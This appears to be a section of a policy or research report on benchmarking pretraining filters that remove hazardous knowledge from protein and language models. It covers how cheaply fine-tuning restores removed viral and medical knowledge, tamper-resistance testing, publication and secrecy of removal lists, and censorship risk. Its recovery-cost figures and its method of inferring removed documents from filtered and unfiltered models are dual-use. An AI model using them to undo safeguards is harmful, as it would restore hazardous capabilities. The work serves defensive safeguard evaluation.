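The clearest example of several filters compared under one training recipe comes from biology. ESM-2 is a family of models that learn from protein sequences by predicting hidden amino acids. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports training ESM-2 models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. The four filters are nested, so each one deletes everything that the narrower ones delete.

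| What the filter deletes | Sequences | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect animals, plants or other eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, plus similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The researchers sorted the proteins with public databases, so the experiment tests how much a developer should delete and hardly tests how well a filter identifies its target. Comparing text classifiers would require answering a harder question.

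Deleting more data raised the loss on viral proteins only modestly. In models with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter deleted 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the average loss on these proteins only 1.6 times as much, by 0.161 nats against 0.102. (The paper also mentions a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats at this size, presumably for a group of proteins that filtering affected more.) The narrower filters mainly affected the loss on the virus families they had deleted, with little change for other viruses. Even the broadest filter hardly changed the loss on non-viral proteins. On these measures, a developer has little reason to prefer a narrow filter.

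The effect of filtering grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without a filter, but by only 0.071, little more than a third as much, with a filter that deleted all viruses. On non-viral proteins, the ones the models were meant for, it rose by about 0.23 with or without the filter.

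Further training on the deleted proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. The researchers tested the models only at intervals during this training, so the table gives ranges. It covers models trained with the broadest filter and uses the paper's price of $4 per H100-hour.

| Parameters | Predicting viral sequences (10¹⁸ operations) | Cost | Predicting mutation effects (10¹⁸ operations) | Cost |
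|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8M and 35M | Under 0.04 | Under $1 | Under 0.15 | Under $1 |
| 150M | 0.29–0.44 | $1–$1.50 | Under 0.15 | Under $1 |
| 650M | 4.1–4.6 | $14–$15 | 0.6–1.2 | $2–$4 |
| 3B | 14–24 | $47–$79 | 4.8–7.1 | $16–$23 |

The cost rises steeply with model size, and the researchers suggest it could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. At 3 billion parameters, however, restoring the knowledge still takes less than half a percent of the computing power used for pretraining. The figure of about $80 leaves out the work of finding the data. Leaving it out is reasonable for proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public, but it may not be for text about weapons.

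The sequence figures in the table are for viruses that infect bacteria and viruses without a clear classification, which took the most training to restore. The proteins most affected by filtering recovered much faster. In the 650-million-parameter models, they were back at the unfiltered level by the first check, after at most 0.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. This is the best evidence that a recovery test adds information, because a large initial drop did not necessarily take much training to reverse.

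At the same size, restoring the viral performance also raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, which is more than filtering had raised it. Contest organizers would have to specify how much other ability a model may lose and still count as recovered.

The study is strong evidence that these models can recover the removed knowledge with little additional training. It is weaker evidence on how the four filters compare, because it has only one training run for each model and filter, and includes only the two broadest filters at the 3-billion-parameter size.

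The amount of training needed to restore removed knowledge can depend as much on the measure as on the model. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. After 0.72 H100-hours of further training, the model predicted the sequences of a virus species it had not trained on about as well as it predicted harmless sequences. For predictions of mutation effects, 28.9 H100-hours raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a different model trained without such a filter. The two amounts of training differ by a factor of 40. Neither shows how much training full recovery would take, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. A contest with a fixed training recipe would always have that baseline.

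### Why medical text needed so few tokens

*DETER* reports that removed knowledge can be restored far more easily in language models. The figures below show what its filtered one-billion-parameter models need to match the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed, an archive of biomedical papers.

| Protection | Medical tokens needed to reach the target |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10M |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15M |
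| Token filtering | 0.23M |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09M |

With suppression, which trains the model against the deleted documents, recovery took twenty times as much training. The first row is more surprising, because 100,000 tokens is only about the length of a novel, or two or three training steps. *Deep Ignorance* used about 3,000 times as much text.

Much of this gap probably comes from the target used to measure recovery. The unfiltered model in *DETER* had trained on educational web pages, so it was not especially good at predicting research papers, and the filtered model's loss on PubMed was only 0.21 higher. Brief training on papers can make up that difference by teaching the model their style and vocabulary, even if it learns hardly any medicine. A check in *DETER* supports this explanation. When a filtered model with 521 million parameters reached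 the PubMed target, its loss on the correct answers to medical questions was still 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.37 before the further training. By this measure the model had not recovered at all, and *Deep Ignorance* had judged its models by questions.

A loss target can be much harder to reach when the unfiltered model has trained on the same kind of material as the test. That was the case for the protein models, the largest of which needed roughly a billion tokens to recover.

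The proxy domain must also explain part of the gap. Medicine overlaps with biology and with everyday writing about health, so a filtered model still learns many of the terms and ideas in medical papers. The topics in WMDP-Bio are narrower and more technical. A model with one billion parameters and about 20 billion training tokens also learns little medicine even without filtering, so its unfiltered level is easier to match than that of a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens. No experiment has varied these factors separately, so nobody can say how much of the 3,000-fold difference each one explains.

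The same caution applies to the twentyfold gain from suppression. The suppressed model started with a PubMed loss 8 nats above the unfiltered model's, so some of the extra training may only have repaired its ability to process medical writing. In longer runs, its loss on medical questions ended up level with the token-filtered model's. *DETER* describes all these budgets as small in absolute terms. Suppression seems to help, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on how one measures it.

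### Removing information is not a guarantee

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that filtering out every trace of a subject does not guarantee that the model will be slow to learn it. Two models can give identical answers to every question and still respond very differently to the same further training, because learning speed also depends on how the weights produce those answers. The proof includes a deliberately simple model that contains no information about its target task and learns it in a single step.

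Rosati and colleagues also ran a short experiment on the *Deep Ignorance* models. They could make the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one disappear, or even reverse, without changing what either model could do beforehand. They suggest that the original resistance may have had little to do with the missing data. That seems too strong a conclusion from three repeats of a few hundred steps, when the original tests ran for about 10,000. But the result does mean that a comparison of how easily models regain knowledge can depend on more than the filter.

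The paper's main claim is the narrower one that no measurement of the information in a released model can guarantee, by itself, that recovery will be slow. Filtering may still slow recovery in practice, and Rosati and colleagues say their result does not count against its usefulness. In a contest, a low score on hazardous questions therefore can't replace a recovery test, and even a recovery test only shows how one set of attempts turned out.

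### The case for a separate result

The argument for measuring recovery is that open-weight developers need to know how easily removed knowledge can be restored. Casper and colleagues argue that safeguards on open weights can only add work for an attacker, and the amount of training needed to restore the knowledge is the most direct measure of that work. A ranking based only on initial scores could favour a filter whose effect disappears after a few dollars' worth of training.

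The compute required is a weaker objection than it seems if the test is small. The four runs in *Deep Ignorance* used about 34 H200-hours, a tiny addition to a pretraining run. A thorough test takes much more. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine ways of tampering with each of 21 open-weight models and searched 40 settings for each, or 360 attempts per model. If every attempt took 10 H200-hours, testing one model would use nearly as many chip-hours as pretraining one at DataComp-LM's 7B-1x scale.

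Such a search may be necessary, because weak attempts make safeguards look strong. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers of tamper-resistant models often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, while independent testers usually break the best of these models within several hundred. *TamperBench* mainly tests whether models still refuse harmful requests, so its results don't carry over directly to filtering. But who runs the test probably matters for filtering too, so the organisers should run it themselves, using the same methods for every entry.

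Even with honest testing, the result depends on the procedure. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring the knowledge took almost nine times as much further training after token removal as after document filtering. In *DETER*, it took about twice as much. Changing the optimizer used in both pretraining and further training roughly doubled the amount needed for one small filtered model, from 0.13 to 0.27 million tokens.

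The choice of unit can reverse a trend. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less further training as a share of pretraining, whereas the protein researchers found that larger models need more when the task is predicting sequences. One likely reason is that the protein models all had the same amount of pretraining, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text. If pretraining gets longer and the amount of further training needed stays the same, the share falls even though the attacker has to do just as much training.

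The most serious objection is that the amount of training needed to restore the knowledge depends on the model's general ability to learn as well as on the filter. A filter that deleted all of biology would leave a model that learns any biological subject slowly, and its slow recovery would look like a success. A fixed recipe removes differences in training method, but it doesn't solve this problem. As a control, organisers could also train every model on two harmless subjects, one close to the forget domain and one that none of the filters had touched. If a model is slow to learn both of these as well as the forget domain, the filter has probably damaged more than its target.

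These problems are good reasons to keep recovery out of the main ranking. A combined score would need a weight for recovery, and no weight makes sense while changing the recovery target can change the result a thousandfold. Organisers could instead test only the finalists, on a proxy domain, and report each model's scores after fixed amounts of further training, such as 1, 10, 100 and 300 million tokens. They would then not have to decide exactly when a model has recovered. The scores should cover both questions and loss, since a model can catch up on one long before the other.

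The unfiltered model should get the same further training, because it will improve too. If the filtered model only reaches the level where the unfiltered one started, an attacker would still do better with the unfiltered model. Organisers could also repeat the test with a tenth of the text to find out whether a filter makes an attacker collect more data or just use more computing time. For an attacker who already has a computer but few good documents, only the need for more data would be much of an obstacle.

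## What can be published so that others can repeat the comparison?

Organisers could publish almost everything that other groups need to repeat a comparison of hazard filters. The filter and the list of documents it removed are harder to publish safely. If the pool is public, an attacker can use either one to find text about the forget domain, and collecting that text may be the hardest part of restoring removed knowledge.

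### What two projects have released

The two most relevant projects have released most of what a repetition needs.

| Item | *DataComp-LM* | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text before hazard filtering | Pool of 240 trillion tokens | 410 million pretraining and 89 million annealing documents |
| Filter | Processing code and the quality classifier's weights | Code, but no classifier weights in the release list |
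| Removed documents | Can be found by comparing the pool with the finished dataset | Withheld |
| Training | Code and settings | Settings and the random starting weights |
| Models | Trained models | 18 models, most with checkpoints from during training |
| Tests | 53 tasks and tools for finding leaked questions | Both corrected versions of WMDP-Bio |

The size of the DataComp-LM pool limits who can use it. The pool contains 200 billion documents and takes up 370 terabytes when compressed. At the same ratio of storage to text, the sample for the smallest scale would take about 0.7 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and the sample for the largest would take about 24 terabytes.

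The collection that O'Brien and colleagues published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, includes four models saved before annealing. Another group could take the one trained on blocklist-filtered web text, run its own filter on the annealing documents, and train on only the last 50 billion tokens. That would take roughly 1,300 H100-hours, and the group could compare its results directly with those for the Strong and Weak Filters. Of the useful experiments anyone could run now, this one probably takes the least compute, though it tests a filter only on annealing data. To reproduce the original procedure closely, the group might also need the optimizer's internal state, which EleutherAI was still uploading when it wrote the baseline model's page.

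The collection does not separately record the order in which the models trained on the documents. Order matters because deleting documents shifts everything after them, so a filtered and an unfiltered model train on different batches even where their text is the same. Minder and colleagues avoided this in their own filtering experiment by leaving the harmful documents in place and masking the loss on them, so both models processed identical batches. This removes one source of chance variation, but publishing the mask would reveal the full list of removed documents.

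### Other open corpora

FineWeb-Edu, which Rathi and Radford used, has 1.3 trillion tokens selected from the 15 trillion in FineWeb. Both collections and the classifier that scored the pages are public, so anyone can look up what this quality filter rejected. A hazard-filter contest could use either collection, though FineWeb-Edu would suit small models better.

Dolma 3 is another possible pool. Minder and colleagues scored a sample of about 500 million of its documents with the SafeLM classifier and released their code, data, models and checkpoints. Researchers do sometimes publish something close to a list of flagged text. In this dataset, every document that SafeLM rated harmful has an added comment, as does an equal amount of harmless text. The release seems unlikely to help an attacker much, because SafeLM detects many kinds of harmful writing and most of the pages it rates as severe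 are benign.

EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1* describes the Common Pile, a corpus of 8 terabytes of openly licensed or public-domain text. Copyright owners are less likely to force the withdrawal of such text, so a contest based on it should stay repeatable for longer. Organisers would first have to check that the corpus teaches a model enough about the forget domain for filtering to have a measurable effect. They could do this without any training, because EleutherAI also released two models trained on the corpus, one on a trillion tokens and one on two trillion. If these models score near chance on the cloze version of WMDP-Bio, the corpus is probably unsuitable on its own.

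### What outsiders can do with open text

The most obvious use of a published benchmark is to run a new filter on the same documents and see where it disagrees with an old one. Reading a sample of the disagreements doesn't require training a model, and it often shows why the filters disagree. For example, one filter may delete every news story about a pandemic, while another misses papers that use an older name for a virus.

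Open text also lets researchers investigate knowledge that survives filtering. If a filtered model still answers questions about one virus correctly, a researcher can search for the answers in the roughly 375 million pretraining documents left by the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*. If several pages contain the facts, the filter missed those pages, and they would make good training examples for its next version. If no page does, the model may have guessed or pieced the answer together from harmless text. This kind of search is one way to study whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that passed a filter, which Casper and colleagues list as an open problem.

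The 101 checkpoints that EleutherAI provides for each pretraining run narrow the search. If they are evenly spaced, consecutive checkpoints are about 5 billion tokens apart, or some 4 million documents. When a model's score on the virus questions jumps between two checkpoints, a researcher can start with the documents from that interval. This requires knowing the order in which the documents were used in training, which someone could probably reconstruct from the training software and its settings. The method works better for a group of questions than for a single one, because a small model's answers fluctuate during training.

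Outside researchers cannot repeat a comparison run on a closed corpus, so disagreements between studies of closed corpora are hard to settle. O'Brien noted that the positive results from *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic were hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative ones, and called for fully transparent research on pretraining. Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can run one company's filter on the other's corpus to find out why their results differ.

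### Why an exact repetition can still fail

Organisers should publish the extracted text as well as any list of web addresses, because pages change and disappear. Common Crawl's archive keeps copies of pages, but researchers still have to extract the readable text from them. *DataComp-LM* reports that replacing Common Crawl's own extracted text with text from either of two other extractors raised the CORE score by at least 2.5 points, nearly as much as the best quality filter added in a separate experiment. Two groups that start from the same archived pages could therefore get noticeably different results if they use different extractors.

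Researchers should also keep their own copy of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained on a deduplicated version of DataComp-LM's data prepared by the company Zyphra. They published the exact documents they used, so others don't depend on Zyphra keeping its version online and unchanged. A second host would also help, because a single site may not be available everywhere. For example, China blocked Hugging Face in 2023, according to *Position*, a paper on the misuse of alignment methods (Ball and Hackemann, 2026).

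If a filter sends documents to a company's hosted model for labelling, nobody can recreate its labels after the company retires that model. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download and keep. A contest could require entrants to use downloadable models or give the organisers a copy of all their labels.

### Filtering that developers report but do not describe

Commercial developers disclose far less. O'Brien and colleagues complained of this in 2025, and two releases from late 2026 suggest that little has changed.

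The first is Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters from the company Reflection. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists pretraining filtering for harmful content among the model's safety measures. The only categories it names are sexual or other "not safe for work" material and personal data. It doesn't report how much was removed or compare Beam with an unfiltered model, and it leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future models. Beam scored 52% on the text-only part of a test of practical virology, on which experts scored 21%. The filter apparently never targeted virology, so this score doesn't show that it failed. But someone who read only that Beam's developers had filtered out harmful content could easily assume that the filter covered virology.

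The second is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities, and Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) says it did so by removing hacking data before releasing the weights. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) says the model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training. If Moonshot removed hacking data only from that later training, the base model could still have learned a lot about hacking in pretraining, and the safeguard might be easy to undo.

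Maier credits Moonshot with explaining frankly how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. But the source was a launch post rather than a technical report, and outsiders could not check the figures until the weights were released, which Moonshot promised for early November. O'Brien thought the results on Moonshot's private benchmarks looked weak and that the headlines did not reflect this. Even with the weights, outsiders can measure only the finished model's knowledge. To measure what the filtering changed, they would also need an otherwise identical unfiltered model.

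Developers have understandable reasons for saying little. O'Brien and colleagues mention competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. A company could still report what share of its tokens a hazard filter removed, or train a small pair of models with and without the filter. The training would take little compute by a large developer's standards. Beam's main reinforcement learning run used 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, or about 7 million GPU-hours, while two models of the size and training length used in *Deep Ignorance* would take about 29,000 H100-hours.

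### When a list of removed documents becomes an index

A hazard filter's removal list is a guide to the text that its designers considered dangerous. The list is more useful to an attacker if the filter is more precise, so the best filter in a contest could produce the most dangerous list. The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist removed about 34.5 million pretraining documents. Most of them were probably harmless, but relevant documents would still be about 12 times as common in the list as in the whole corpus. The extra weak filter removed fewer than 4 million documents, and its list would probably contain a much higher proportion of relevant ones.

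O'Brien and colleagues kept their filtered data private "in an abundance of caution", even though it concerned only proxy knowledge. Because the original text is public, anyone could have compared it with the remaining documents to find the removed ones.

Keeping the list of removed documents private achieves little if the filter is public, because anyone with the full list of blocked terms could use a text search to recreate the Strong Filter's removals. Recreating the two-stage filter takes more work because its classifier was trained partly on WMDP's collection of biology papers, which researchers must apply to use. Publishing the classifier's weights would remove the need for those papers.

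The trained models could also partly reveal the list. If both the filtered and the unfiltered model are public, someone could run them on documents from the pool and look for those that the filtered model predicts unusually badly compared with the unfiltered one. The results would be noisy for single documents but might well identify the subjects that were removed. Organisers who consider a list dangerous may therefore have to restrict the models too.

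Organisers can keep the list private and still prove that nobody changed it after the contest. They could publish a cryptographic hash of the whole list, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Later they could show the list to an approved auditor, who would check that it matches the hash. They should not publish a separate hash for each document, because anyone could then hash the documents in the public pool and find out which ones are on the list.

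### What each kind of secrecy costs

Organisers of a contest also have to prevent entrants from fitting their filters to a public test such as WMDP-Bio. They can protect the test and the hazardous text in several ways, and all but the last make the contest less open.

| Method | What it protects | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test questions | The test | The ability to check the questions and scores |
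| Filters submitted privately to the organiser | The filter and removal list | The ability to study or rerun the winning filter |
| Error reports that give only totals | The removed documents | The ability to find mistakes that nobody counted |
| Access on application | Any restricted material | Freedom to take part without approval |
| A harmless proxy domain | Hazardous text, which the contest never handles | No openness, but the results may not apply to real hazards |

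Hidden questions would make it much harder to fit a filter to the test, but public scrutiny has improved WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues could find the 405 questions that models guess from the options alone because they had the whole test. A good compromise would be to publish the questions after each round and write new ones for the next, though this would be expensive. The organiser also has to be independent of the entrants. Moonshot's private benchmarks are hidden tests, but the company set them itself and had an interest in the result.

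If entrants can submit many times, they can learn about the hidden questions by checking whether each change improved their score. The organisers could limit submissions and give entrants only rounded scores until the final round.

DataComp-LM favours public datasets or code, but a benchmark for hazardous-content filters could accept private submissions instead. The entrant would send a working filter to the organiser, who would run it on the pool, train the models and publish the scores. Companies could then enter filters that they would never publish, and the removal list would stay in one place. Everyone else would have to trust the organiser's results, which would be more reasonable if a second institution repeated a few of the runs.

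Totals can be informative if the categories are well chosen. For each filter, the organiser could report how many documents it removed, broken down by scientific field, language and type of website, and estimate how many were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues published a random sample of the documents their Weak Filter had removed. For a more dangerous subject, the organiser could publish only the harmless documents from such a sample, because other designers can learn from these mistakes and they give an attacker almost no useful information.

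When researchers must apply for access, the owner of the material decides who gets it and can later change the terms or withdraw it. A university researcher will probably find it easier to get approval than an independent one. Entrants without WMDP's papers could not rebuild the *Deep Ignorance* filter from scratch, so organisers who use it as a reference should run it for them.

A two-part contest is probably the most practical arrangement. In the first part, entrants would filter a harmless subject, such as medicine, out of a shared data pool, and the organisers would publish the filters, removal lists, models and tests. Anyone could then repeat the comparison and look for flaws in the method. The second part would use the same pool and training recipe for a hazardous subject, but the organisers would keep the test questions secret and entrants would submit their filters privately. If the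 filter designs ranked similarly in both parts, outsiders would have some reason to trust the results they can't check. Different rankings would be important evidence against using harmless subjects as proxies for hazardous ones.

### Could the same tools serve censorship?

A method that removes knowledge of pathogens could also remove knowledge of a massacre or an opposition party. Ball and Hackemann argue that censors can use alignment methods in general, including pretraining filters. They consider filtering the hardest of these methods to misuse, because it requires control of the whole training process and very large computing power. It also has the deepest effect, since a model can't output a fact it never learned unless someone supplies it later.

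A 2024 *Financial Times* report cited by Ball and Hackemann describes Chinese AI companies already removing "problematic" information from their training data and building lists of keywords that conflict with "core socialist values". This technique is much like the first stage of the *Deep Ignorance* filter, and *Deep Ignorance* says its method can be applied to other subjects.

A public benchmark could help censors, even though they evidently don't need one to build a keyword list. It would identify the filters that remove one subject most thoroughly while leaving the model good at everything else. A government that wanted a capable but politically ignorant model would want such a filter. This is a real drawback of publishing the best filters, and limiting a contest to scientific subjects would not eliminate it.

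The main reply is that when the pool and the filter are public, anyone can check whether the filter has removed pages about politics or history. Ball and Hackemann themselves want better auditing and do not call for an end to alignment research. But a censor has no reason to enter an open contest, so openness is mainly a check on developers who are already honest. The reply is also weakest for hazard filters, because organisers would keep their removal lists private, and political text could be hidden in those lists.

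Organisers can reduce that risk by publishing the removal rates for news, history and politics, and by letting an independent auditor read the full list. These checks would be useful even if nobody intended censorship. The *Deep Ignorance* classifier often deleted non-technical writing about Covid-19, which includes much of the public argument about how governments handled the pandemic.

Omissions can also spread from one model to another. Ball and Hackemann cite evidence that Western models give censored answers when prompted in Simplified Chinese, because Chinese government control has shaped the text available for training. Models trained on a popular hazard-filtered corpus could similarly inherit gaps that their developers never chose, so the corpus's publishers should state which subjects they removed and how much harmless text they removed in the process.
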